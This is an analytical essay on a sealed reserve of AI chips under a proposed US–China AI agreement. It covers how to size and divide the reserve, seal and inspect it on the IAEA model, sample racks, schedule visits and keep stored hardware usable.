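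More hawkish Americans would want a large reserve as well as a large share. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China favours arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to the rules. It compares China to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear agreements. Those cases are good evidence that governments cheat, but weak evidence of what China's leaders intend. An official who accepted the argument would assume that China had a large covert stockpile, and would therefore want a larger reserve.

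The critique of the AI Futures Project adds a different American worry, that China's economy may depend less on AI chips and China could therefore gain an advantage by deliberately setting off the mutual destruction. Owning 80% of the surviving chips would give the United States some protection. But China could see that share as a reason for the United States to end the deal. Both countries would lose nearly all their computing power, so neither would have a strong motive unless its government cared much more about its relative position than about its economy.

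### Current holdings and equal shares

The parties could instead divide the reserve in proportion to the chips each owns when they sign. According to a campaign page by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, the United States controls 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%. That is an American lead of 5 to 1, half the 10 to 1 lead implied by shares of 80% and 8%. The United States could then never be sure of staying five times ahead, however large the reserve, because a single hidden Chinese chip would push the ratio below that. Using the signing date would also encourage each side to buy as many chips as possible before the count. A date in the past would avoid that, but each government would argue for the year that suited it.

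Shares of the reserve could also track shares of the running stock, reaching 35/20/45 in 2040. If the agreement collapsed, relative positions would then stay the same, and China would lose nothing by carrying out its threat to retaliate. But the United States would lose the protection against a stronger China that Davidson wants to preserve.

Equal shares have a precedent in New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Unequal limits can cause resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. But New START's equal limits suited two countries with similar arsenals. If the United States had five or ten times as many chips as China, it would give up far more under equal shares.

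China might also struggle to fill an equal share. If China and the United States each supplied 44% of a reserve of 10 million chips, China would have to seal 4.4 million. The AI Futures Project forecasts a world stock of perhaps 30 million chips in December 2026, while the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2022 would bring it to 45 million. If China owned 15% of that stock, it would have 4.5 to 7 million chips and would have to switch most of them off.

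| Division of 10 million (US/China/rest) | US lead, nobody cheats | China hides 0.5 million | US hides 0.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/8/12 | 10 to 1 | 6.2 to 1 | 10.6 to 1 |
| 75/15/10 | 5 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 35/20/45 | 1.8 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 44/44/12 | 1 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

A larger reserve can make it easier to agree on shares. Suppose the United States insists on having at least three times as many chips as China, even if China has hidden 500,000. China insists that the United States have no more than four times as many chips as it does, even if the United States has hidden 500,000. The rest of the world holds 12% of the reserve. With a reserve of 10 million chips, China needs at least 18.6% and the United States will allow at most 18.3%, so they can't agree. With 20 million, any Chinese share from 18.1% to 20.1% satisfies both, because 500,000 hidden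 chips are a smaller fraction of the reserve. But doubling the reserve also doubles the number of sealed chips that someone could use to break out of the agreement.

### A fixed reserve and a growing running stock

Plan A's running stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, according to Forethought, compared with the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured. It grows about fivefold again in the following year, then around 1.6-fold a year. At these rates, the plan's stock increases a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

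If 200 million chips were running at the start, a reserve of 10 million would equal 5% of them. By 2033 it would equal 0.05% of running chips, and by 2040 there would be one sealed chip for every 200,000 running.

The reserve would then matter only if the parties destroyed almost all other chips. Suppose an attack left one running chip in a thousand, which would normally count as a complete success. In 2030 that would be 200,000 chips, and the reserve would still determine who was ahead. In 2040 it would be 2 billion, 200 times the entire reserve, and the reserve would be irrelevant. China alone would be running 400 billion chips by then, and could match the American reserve by saving one in 50,000 of them.

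A fixed reserve is enough as long as nobody can hide more chips, because the sizing formula depends on the covert stockpile. If a cheat could keep diverting the same fraction of a growing supply, its 500,000 hidden chips would become 50 million by 2033, and the United States would need a reserve of 625 million to stay five times ahead. Raising the reserve in step with the running stock would not be a good solution, because a reserve kept at 5% of that stock would reach 100 billion chips by 2040, 500 times the number running when the deal began, and a collapse of the deal would then start a far faster race.

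The parties would therefore have to revisit the reserve's size periodically, and Plan A has no procedure for doing so. The critique of the AI Futures Project argues that the plan details how each country could destroy the other's chips but barely covers how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and preferred to let governments handle disputes case by case, though it would welcome a better design. Under that approach, the parties would have to reopen the argument over shares whenever one of them wanted to change the reserve's size.

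### Safer models and chips that run only those models

A reserve of AI chips would let a government train new models, which it would be in a hurry to do if the agreement collapsed. If the reserve also held the parameters of a safer, capable model, the government could use that model at once and would have less need to rush out a dangerous one.

Such a model would need a lot of chips, an extra requirement that the designers call a "safety tax", and few chips would be left after a collapse. If the safer model took ten times as much computing power to do the same work, the United States could do no more with its 8 million chips than China could with 800,000 and an efficient model. The tax would cancel the whole American lead, and leaders who saw this would be tempted to leave the safer model in storage.

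The designers also suggest chips that can run only a safer model. Governments could store far more of these than ordinary accelerators, because they couldn't be used for training. Under Plan A, the AIs that the international consortium releases to the public should also be bad at AI research, so chips that ran only those models would add little to a race. They could still help a developer train a new model on an existing one's answers, a technique called distillation. Larsen lists better ways to limit what developers gain from distillation among the subjects that need more work.

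Negotiators could divide these chips by population or by each country's share of the running stock, rather than 80/8/12. That would offer China and the rest of the world something in return for accepting a small share of the accelerators. But nobody can update a model built into a chip's circuits, so each country would have to keep replacing its stock as better models appeared.

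## Sealing the hardware and inspecting it

A reserve of the right size is useful only if the chips in it exist, work and stay switched off. If a tenth of China's 800,000 sealed H100-equivalents were empty cases, the missing 80,000 would probably be in a covert stockpile the size of the Horinger data centre. So inspectors have to check what goes into a store as carefully as what comes out.

Negotiators would have to borrow most of the procedure for sealing and inspecting the chips. They could adopt the seals, cameras and sampling rules used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes for signs that a state is diverting material to weapons. They could take methods of counting chips from recent proposals for inspecting data centres.

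### Why it is easier to verify that a chip is off

Inspectors verifying a running chip have to know what it is computing, because a company can use the same hardware to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. But no owner wants a rival's inspectors reading its code and data. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task into confirming that declared work is what the owner claims and ruling out undeclared work. They propose six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect states could get around the first three, which are technical, until engineers make substantial progress.

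An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluded that inspectors could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They would need special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified facility that could run checks without exposing anyone's secrets. The prototypes are still small. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that recomputes work done on a single rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) judged on 1 December that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With current technology, any chips left on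 would need continuous on-site monitoring, according to the commentary on *Article VII* of MIRI's draft treaty.

A sealed chip avoids most of these difficulties. Without power it can't compute anything, so inspectors don't need to see the owner's code or judge what it does. If an inspector finds the same seal intact in June and in July, that is also evidence that the chip stayed sealed in between, whereas inspecting a running chip gives information only about that moment, unless someone has kept a reliable log.

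In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University in Sweden note that arms inspectors have usually had to find out whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. At a sealed store, inspectors could go back to checking whether an object is there. This would also make recruitment easier, because a store would mostly need technicians who can check seals and serial numbers. According to the same researchers, senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000.

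### Declaring, testing and wiping the chips

A rack of 72 chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, would be worth 180 H100-equivalents. China's share of a 10-million-chip reserve, 800,000 H100-equivalents, would therefore fill about 4,400 such racks.

The owner would first declare the serial number, model and location of every chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up a registry of chips in less than a year. Under their low-tech approach, countries report where their chips are and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample is present. They think most other verification methods would need years of research before they could be used.

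Inspectors could compare the declaration with manufacturers' records, since the UN's brief on verification estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A serial number that no factory issued, or that appeared at two sites, would be an obvious problem. The declaration has to be final before inspectors choose which chips to test. Otherwise the owner could correct the list once it knew where they would look.

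Testing catches an owner who hands over broken or fake chips and keeps the good ones. Inspectors would pick chips at random and watch the owner's staff run an agreed computation on them, with no connection to outside networks. A genuine chip would return the right answer at the right speed. A fake could easily display a false serial number, but matching the speed would be hard.

An electronic identity check would be quicker but less reliable. Some AI chips, including the H100, contain a private cryptographic key that can identify them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect such a key against the most capable governments. A government that extracted one could make another chip pass for the original.

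The 4,400 racks contain about 317,000 chips. If 1% were fakes, a random test of about 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% were fakes, inspectors would have to test about 3,000 for the same chance. They would also find some genuine chips that had failed, as hardware in heavy use does. The parties could strike those off the count or let the owner replace them, and investigate further only if there were suspiciously many. Any fake would warrant investigation, because it has no innocent explanation.

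Next, the owner would wipe the hardware to remove its own secrets before foreigners spent years near the machines. The other parties would also want the wipe, to be sure that the racks held no forbidden model ready to run as soon as someone broke the seals. A chip's working memory loses its contents without power, so the main concern is the servers' storage drives, and the simplest solution is to remove them. The permanent memory that holds a machine's basic control software is harder to deal with, and Amodo lists memory wipes among the technical problems it is still working on.

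The owner could keep the parameters of any safer models in the reserve on separate drives with their own seals, and declare a digital fingerprint of each file so inspectors could later confirm that nobody had swapped the model. Wiping has to come after testing, because the tests leave data behind.

### Chips, servers, racks or containers

The parties then have to choose what to seal. The figures in the table assume eight chips per server, nine servers per rack and 20 racks per shipping container.

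| Unit | Number to seal | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 317,000 | Most exact count, slowest to restart | Enormous labour and risk of damage |
| Server | 39,600 | Easy to test and replace | Small enough to carry away |
| Rack | 4,400 | Internal cabling stays in place | Panels and vents need protection |
| Container | 220 | Inspectors can check every seal | One breach exposes 20 racks |

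Sealing individual chips would give the other parties the most warning, because technicians would have to reinstall all of them before the reserve could run. But it would also make the reserve much less useful to an honest owner, and handling hundreds of thousands of delicate parts would ruin some of them. Sealing whole containers would take only 220 seals, so inspectors could check every one on every visit, but a crane could load a container of 3,600 H100-equivalents onto a lorry in a few minutes.

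Racks are probably the best compromise for most of the reserve. A loaded rack can weigh more than a tonne, which makes it too heavy to carry away, and a small team can count 4,400 of them in a day. Servers might be better for older equipment that the owner expects to repair often.

Whichever unit they choose, the parties would gain a good deal by storing the chips apart from power and network equipment. At roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 4,400 racks would need about 560 megawatts. A warehouse with a 1-megawatt connection for lights and air conditioning could run about eight of them. To use the rest, the owner would have to bring in a large power supply or move the racks to a data centre, and inspectors or satellites could detect either. Without fast network links, the racks also couldn't work together on a large training run. If the switches and cables were in another building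 under separate seals, a cheat would have to break into both buildings. However, this arrangement would slow the restart for everyone, including a party that has been cheated and needs the reserve quickly.

### Applying the seals and recording the baseline

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* says a sealing system consists of an enclosure, a seal, and a means of attaching the seal, such as a wire. Inspectors have to examine all three, because a seal on the front door of a rack won't reveal that someone got in by unscrewing the back panel. Ordinary racks have removable panels and large openings for air, so each would probably need a cage or cover that shows any cut. For welded nuclear containers, the agency uses a laser scanner that maps tiny pits and dents on the surface to reveal whether anyone has cut and rewelded the metal.

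Seals reveal tampering but offer no physical protection. Someone with bolt cutters can open one in seconds, though they can't close it again without leaving a trace. Soldiers could therefore empty a sealed store in full view of the cameras. The other parties would get a warning, and their response would depend on the rest of the agreement.

Several of the agency's seals would suit a store of equipment:

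- The metal cap seal is a small copper and brass device on a loop of wire. It is simple and cheap, and the inside of each cap has unique scratches and smears of solder. Inspectors have to cut it off and send it to headquarters in Vienna to confirm that it is genuine.
- A newer passive seal avoids that delay. As Wagman, in *Small device, big effect*, explains, an inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it and compares them with new ones on a later visit. It needs no battery, and the inspector sees at once whether someone has tampered with it.
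- The COBRA seal uses a loop of optical fibres. Closing it cuts some of the fibres at random, which creates a pattern of light that inspectors can photograph and compare.
- The electronic optical seal sends a pulse of light around a fibre loop about eight times a second and records the time of every opening. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, inspectors can read the seal remotely, and up to 32 can share a connection. Its main batteries last two years, though it can also take external power.

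A sensible combination would be a passive seal on every rack, electronic seals on the warehouse doors, and perhaps one long electronic loop through each row. If a loop set off an alarm, inspectors would go to that row and check the passive seals to find the affected rack. The agency's adhesive seals are suitable only for a day or less, so they would mainly suit racks waiting overnight between the test and the permanent seal. Its ultrasonic bolts are for underwater containers.

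When attaching each seal, inspectors would photograph the rack, the seal and the surrounding floor, and record the seal's number beside the serial numbers of the chips inside. Each party would keep a copy of these records. On later visits, inspectors would compare the store with the records and enter any differences in the ledger.

### How the IAEA combines seals, cameras and visits

The agency uses seals and cameras to supplement its accounts of nuclear material, so inspectors don't have to recount everything at each visit. Cameras work best in storage areas, where there are few legitimate reasons to move anything. A chip warehouse should be even easier to watch than a pond of spent fuel, because in most weeks nothing in it should move.

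The agency normally covers a store with at least two cameras. They must take still pictures often enough to catch a moving item at least twice, so inspectors can see which way it went. If a crew needed ten minutes to unbolt a rack and wheel it out, a picture every four minutes would be enough. At that rate, one of the agency's older cameras, which stores up to 150,000 images, could run for over a year before its memory filled up.

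IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* gives intervals between surveillance pictures of one second to ten minutes or more, with longer intervals in stores. Gabor Hadfi, who led the agency's surveillance team, explained that where people need a crane to move material, less frequent pictures can still reveal suspicious activity. Heavy racks would also allow less frequent pictures. Inspectors could seal the lifting equipment too. IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* includes cranes among the things that the agency's metal seals hold in place.

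For material that is hard to reach, the agency often covers each likely removal route with two devices that work on different principles, such as a seal and a camera, so that a single trick or fault can't defeat both. It typically pairs COBRA seals with metal caps for the same reason.

Inspectors still have to visit, to examine the seals and check that the cameras are showing the real room. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes several kinds of visit that would be useful for chips. Inspectors might arrive on a random date or at short notice, so that the owner has no time to hide violations. They might also visit two sites at once, in case the owner moves the same material from one to the other to have it counted twice, which the agency calls "borrowing". A state with several chip stores could try the same thing with chips.

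### How many racks to check on each visit

Counting 4,400 racks is quick, but examining every seal and enclosure is slow, so inspectors can examine a random sample. Let N be the number of items in the store, d the number of missing items that inspectors must be able to detect, b the chance of failing to detect them that the parties will accept, and n the number of items to examine. Racks that the owner has replaced with dummies also count as missing.

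If inspectors examine n of N racks, any particular missing rack has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all d of them escape is approximately (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and rearranging gives:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Suppose the parties want to catch the loss of 44 racks, or 1% of the store, and accept a 5% chance of missing it. Inspectors then need to check n = 4,400 × (1 − 0.05^(1/44)), or about 290 racks per visit. The formula slightly overstates the risk, because each missing rack left out of the sample makes the next one more likely to be included. The true chance of missing all 44 is about 4.9%.

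The agency uses the same reasoning for nuclear fuel. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies. A thief would need 15 of them to obtain a "significant quantity" of low-enriched uranium, enough that the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb from it. To have a 50% chance of detecting such a theft, inspectors test five assemblies at random and count the rest. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials used in bombs, the agency aims for a 90% chance, so a 95% target for chips would be stricter.

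| Racks missing | H100-equivalents missing | Sample for a 95% chance | For 90% | For 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 79,000 | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| 44 | 7,900 | 290 | 225 | 69 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 1,140 | 905 | 295 |
| 1 | 180 | 4,180 | 3,960 | 2,200 |

The number of racks inspectors must examine depends much more on the fraction missing than on the size of the store. The American share of the same reserve would fill 44,000 racks, and inspectors would need to examine about 299 of them to catch a 1% loss, only nine more than in the Chinese store. But 1% of the American store is 79,000 H100-equivalents. To catch a loss of 44 racks, or 0.1%, they would need to examine about 2,900.

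Negotiators would therefore have to decide how many missing chips would matter. Nuclear inspectors can start from the amount of material in a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, but there is no such natural threshold for AI chips. Negotiators could set one by comparing the missing chips with the largest covert stockpile that the other parties already plan for. If 44 racks went missing from the Chinese store, their 7,900 H100-equivalents would increase a covert stockpile of 500,000 by less than 2%, so 44 racks seems a reasonable threshold for that store.

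Inspectors are also likely to detect small thefts eventually. If 10 racks disappeared, inspectors who checked 290 racks would have a 49% chance of finding the loss on one visit, but a 98% chance over six visits if they drew a new random sample each time.

All these figures assume that inspectors recognise every dummy they examine. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of identifying it as defective. If inspectors identified only 80% of the dummies they examined, they would have to examine about 360 racks instead of 290 to have the same chance of catching the loss.

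The work would be manageable. At ten minutes a rack, six inspectors could check 290 racks in about a day. With monthly visits, they would examine about 3,500 seals a year in the Chinese store. Wagman says the agency verified 17,000 passive seals worldwide in 2021. If the inspectors examined every rack each month, they would check nearly 53,000 seals a year.

### How often to visit

Even a perfect inspection is useless if it comes after the chips are running. In the worst case, the owner breaks the seals just after the inspectors leave, and nobody finds out until the next visit. The other parties then need time to respond before the restart is complete. If I is the interval between visits, T the restart time and R the time that the others need to respond, then:

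I < T − R

If the restart takes 60 days and the other parties need 30 days to respond, inspectors must visit at least every 30 days, or cameras must run continuously. Visits can fall on random dates as long as no gap between them exceeds 30 days.

The time it takes to report a broken seal also affects how often inspectors must visit. If they had to send metal caps to a laboratory and wait a week for the result, they would need to visit at least every 23 days. This is a good reason to prefer seals that they can verify on the spot.

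A reserve that restarts quickly needs closer watching. If the restart took 35 days, the visits would have to be five days apart, and it would be cheaper to keep inspectors there permanently or rely on cameras. If it took 20 days, even a camera that raised the alarm immediately would leave the other parties ten days short of the time they need to respond. The parties would then have to slow the restart, perhaps by moving the network equipment to another site, or find a way to respond faster. Since any estimate of restart time is uncertain, the inspectors should use the shortest credible one.

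The IAEA schedules its visits around a similar deadline. Geist explains that it normally aims to detect a diversion within the time a state would need to convert the material for a weapon. That target doesn't include extra time for other governments to respond, so the rule for chips is stricter.

Whether the others can respond in time depends on what they do. If they can only open their own reserves, and these also take 60 days to restart, then R is at least 60 and they can never be ready before the cheat. They would lag by the time they took to notice and decide. With monthly visits and five days of deliberation, this could be 35 days, which might be tolerable in a slow race but could lose them a fast one. To respond within 30 days, they would need a quicker measure, such as cutting off the power supply or threatening the cheat's running chips.

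### Who should do the inspecting

The interval rule favours continuous monitoring, but rival governments have not usually monitored each other that way. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties between 1959 and 2015. They found that inspectors from international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one treaty party to another. Treaties between two countries rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties among many countries use inspectors from international bodies 47% of the time.

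The study came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and its results are correlations. International bodies may use more remote monitoring simply because they have hundreds of sites to cover. Still, the pattern suggests that a sealed reserve would be awkward for an agreement between only the United States and China. Judging by past treaties between two countries, each side would probably make occasional visits, but a reserve that can restart quickly needs people or instruments watching it every day.

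One solution is to create a joint body with its own cameras. Cost would not be a serious obstacle, since the IAEA found that sending data from a site cost about as much per month as a home internet connection. Deciding who sees the pictures is harder. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) warns people working on AI not to confuse two traditions of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes remain civilian, while states in arms-control treaties verify one another's compliance with agreed limits. A sealed reserve would use the IAEA's tools to verify an arms-control agreement.

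The IAEA does not, as a rule, share detailed data from its equipment with individual states. But American officials are unlikely to accept a neutral body's assurance that China's reserve is intact without seeing the evidence, and Chinese officials would feel the same way about the American reserve, so a joint body would probably have to send the same pictures and seal readings to both governments at the same time. Both should find this easier to accept than cameras in a working data centre, because pictures of closed racks in a dark warehouse reveal little.

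The other solution is to station inspectors at the gate. For 13 years under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A few dozen people could watch each chip store continuously without any new institution. This would be affordable if each side had two or three large stores, but much less so if it had fifty. Scher and Thiergart recommend gathering chips at a small number of sites for similar reasons, although a few large stores would be easier for an enemy to destroy.

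Panda argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. The same is probably true of verifying AI chips, because a better seal will not persuade a government that refuses to let foreigners count its chips.

### How the routine fails

A cheat might replace real racks with dummies. Counting the racks would not reveal this, but mismatched serial numbers, a broken enclosure or a failed test on a sampled chip might. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification, so inspectors can't assume that a seal is impossible to copy. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on monitoring chips in use, treats guards and access controls as a prerequisite and doesn't rely on tamper-evident seals alone. Any of the drivers, guards and technicians involved in replacing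 dozens of racks might also reveal the swap, and Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes need no new technology.

Broken seals will usually have ordinary causes, such as a careless forklift driver, a dead battery or a leaking roof. If one seal in a thousand broke by accident each month, a store with 4,400 seals would have four or five broken ones a month. A government that treated each of them as a breakout would soon wreck the agreement. With two independent seals on every rack, both would fail by accident on the same rack in the same month only about once in 19 years. This would happen more often if one forklift could break both, so the seals should be on different parts of the rack. The normal response to a single broken seal should be to test the chips inside, look at the camera pictures and put on a new seal.

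Camera gaps are more worrying because they affect many racks at once. The IAEA warns that loss of light eventually makes surveillance inconclusive, and it has developed a battery-powered lamp as a backup. Inspectors can estimate the harm from a gap by calculating how many racks the owner could have moved during it. If a store has one loading bay and each rack takes 15 minutes to remove, the owner could take 24 racks during a six-hour gap. To have a 95% chance of catching that loss, inspectors would need to examine about 520 racks on a special visit. Repeated short gaps deserve more suspicion than their length alone would justify, particularly if they always happen at night or at the same site.

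Refused access is the hardest to interpret, because an owner can have an innocent reason to close a building, such as a fire or an epidemic. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a violation in itself, and that in nuclear non-proliferation others may presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a substantive breach. For a chip reserve, the interval rule sets a deadline. If inspectors must visit every 30 days and last came 25 days ago, the owner has five days to let them in or offer a good substitute, such as live pictures and remote seal readings. After that, the other parties can no longer be sure of having time to respond, whatever the reason for the delay.

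Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron, and they recommend triggers that don't depend on one state accusing another. A missed deadline at one chip store could automatically trigger same-day inspections of all the owner's other stores. If inspectors were refused entry there too, the other governments would have good reason to begin preparing their own reserves.

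## Keeping stored chips usable and estimating the time to restart them

An intact seal is good evidence that a rack is the one its owner declared, but not that the rack still works after ten years. An owner that neglected its reserve might discover failures only after breaking the seals. Each owner therefore has to maintain its hardware, and the other parties need a realistic estimate of how soon the chips could be running.

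Nobody appears to have published a study of AI servers left switched off for years. They have been too new and valuable to leave idle. The available evidence comes from simpler chips, from individual components such as capacitors, and from servers in constant use.

### What ages in a switched-off server

Moisture is probably the main threat to stored chips. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, explains in *Electronic components* (2017) that moisture can seep into plastic packaging and circuit boards and make their layers separate. Moisture also corrodes metal, especially if contaminants such as chlorine are present. Tin-plated contacts can grow whiskers, fine metal hairs that may cause short circuits. Heat can erase some memory chips that normally keep their contents without power, and a server that lost its control software this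 way might not start.

Simple chips seem to last well in decent conditions. Smith, Lange and colleagues, in *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, examined 56 batches of Texas Instruments chips stored for 10 to 21 years below 30°C and 80% humidity. They soldered five to ten samples from each batch, and none failed. Texas Instruments sells the chips, so it has an interest in this result. The chips were also small, with at most 104 connections, whereas an AI accelerator has thousands and sits beside stacks of memory. The study mainly tested whether old chips could still be soldered, which hardly matters for accelerators that are already on their boards.

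The aluminium electrolytic capacitors often found in server power supplies are a bigger worry. In these, a thin layer of oxide separates metal foil from a liquid. The manufacturer KEMET explains that the liquid slowly eats away the oxide and that applying a voltage repairs it. A capacitor left without power for too long can burst when it is switched on, because the repair happens too fast and releases a lot of hydrogen. Another manufacturer, AIC tech, generally allows up to three years of storage without voltage, at 5 to 35°C and below 75% humidity.

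This damage is usually reversible. KEMET recommends applying the normal voltage for about an hour while limiting the current. Teverovsky (2023), in *Degradation of Aluminum and Tantalum Wet Electrolytic Capacitors during High Temperature Storage*, tested capacitors intended for spacecraft. In one batch, the current leaking through the oxide rose 15-fold during storage at 125°C and 25-fold at 150°C, but applying a voltage eliminated such increases. The damage should occur much more slowly in a cool warehouse. However, ordinary capacitors also lose liquid through their rubber seals, and applying a voltage does not restore it.

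Batteries and cooling systems also deteriorate in storage. The coin cell that keeps a server's clock running goes flat after some years, and larger backup batteries lose capacity even when unused. In liquid-cooled racks, rubber gaskets harden and old coolant can corrode the narrow channels above the chips. Technicians could drain and dry the channels before storage, but they would have to refill them and check for leaks before a restart.

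### What the storage standards cover

IPC/JEDEC's *Handling, Packing, Shipping and Use of Moisture, Reflow, and Process Sensitive Devices* (2018), the best-known set of moisture rules, explains how to dry chips and pack them in moisture-proof bags, which protects them for at least 12 months. The rules apply only to chips that have not yet been soldered, because soldering can heat a damp chip to more than 200°C and the expanding vapour may crack it. Chips in a finished server are at risk of cracking this way again only if a repair involves soldering.

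The IEC has a series of standards for storage that may last longer than 12 months. IEC's *Electronic components* (2018), the part on storage methods, covers periodic checks, dry nitrogen and a second layer of containment. For capacitors and similar parts, IEC's *Electronic components* (2020) adds renewing the dry packing and reassessing the stock. IEC's *Electronic components* (2021) covers fully assembled boards, as do SAE International's guidelines, *Long-Term Storage (LTS) of Electronic Devices* (2025). A draft from IEC (2020) pointed out that different parts of a single module can need different conditions, which makes assembled equipment harder to store.

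A warehouse at 20°C and about 40% humidity would be well within the limits given by AIC tech and Texas Instruments. Much drier air would slow corrosion further but make damage from static electricity more likely. The IEC warns that even following its standard doesn't guarantee that the parts will work afterwards.

### How running chips wear out

Chips in use are under much more strain than stored chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in another Meta training job, on about 32,000 chips. Hardware caused 78% of these interruptions.

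Most interruptions don't destroy a chip, so estimates of permanent losses are lower and less certain. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* attributes an annual failure rate of 9% to a Meta study. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. But according to the blogger Goedecke, Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

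At a failure rate of 9% a year, about 62% of chips would survive five years of use, so a covert stockpile would shrink unless failed chips were replaced. A secret project that ran 500,000 chips and could not replace any would have about 310,000 left. If chips in a sealed reserve failed at 1% a year, which is only a guess, about 95% would survive the same period.

### Upkeep under seal

Climate control is the easiest part of the upkeep. It needs little power, and inspectors could read the temperature and humidity records remotely. A sudden rise in humidity would usually mean a broken air conditioner, but it might also mean that somebody had secretly opened a door.

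The owner could restore the capacitors without running any chips. In many modern racks, the power supplies slide out as separate units, so technicians could connect them to a test bench once a year. The power supplies would need to be outside the sealed enclosure or have their own seals.

Spare parts are a bigger problem for the agreement. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates from two and a half years of error records that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover failures. For a reserve of 10 million H100-equivalents, that would be 500,000 to 2 million spares, at least as many as in the covert stockpile used to size the reserve. The parties should therefore count spare accelerators as part of the reserve and seal them too.

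It is hard to predict which spares the owner will need. Memory attached to the chips caused 23% of interruptions in the job that Salpekar and colleagues described, more than any other single cause. But in the system Cui studied, memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the chip's hardware. Keeping complete spare servers would avoid guessing, though they cost more and take up more space than parts. The owner would also have to buy them early, because manufacturers stop making old models.

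Inspectors could test the reserve each year by choosing 60 racks at random and watching the owner run them. If all 60 worked, the inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the racks in the reserve were faulty. A warehouse with a 1-megawatt connection could run about eight racks at a time, so the test would take eight days if each batch took a day. Eight racks contain only 1,440 H100-equivalents, too few for a serious secret training run.

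The parties would need to agree on what counts as a faulty rack. If one chip in 500 had failed, 13% of 72-chip racks would contain at least one failed chip, although nearly all of their computing power would still be available. Reporting the share of chips that work would be more useful.

Tests carry some risk for the owner. Each one breaks a seal, heats and cools the hardware, and could cause a leak in the cooling system. It also shows rivals how reliable the reserve is. If half the racks failed, rivals would know the reserve was weak before the owner could repair it. But if the owner tested the racks without observers, nobody else could be sure that it was only testing them.

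Replacing failed units one for one keeps the reserve at its agreed size. Inspectors should confirm each failure and watch the owner destroy the old unit, so that no working chips reach a covert stockpile. The replacement has to match the failed unit in H100-equivalents rather than in number of chips, so if the new chips were twice as fast, four of them would replace a server of eight.

### Obsolescence

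A chip stored in perfect condition can still be outdated by the time its owner needs it. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Its GB200 rack, which followed about two years later, draws roughly 120 kilowatts and holds 72 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. That is 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the work done per watt nearly doubled.

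Manufacturers report larger gains in speed. According to Gulf News, Nvidia announced that Rubin, its 2026 chip generation, has 7.5 times better performance than Blackwell, the generation in the GB200 rack. This is weak evidence about energy efficiency, since a faster system can also draw more power.

If efficiency doubles every D years, a chip sealed for t years does 2^(−t/D) times as much work per watt as a new one. If D is two years, a chip sealed for six years does an eighth as much.

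| Years sealed | Efficiency doubles every 2 years | Doubles every 4 years | Doubles every 2 years, then stops after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
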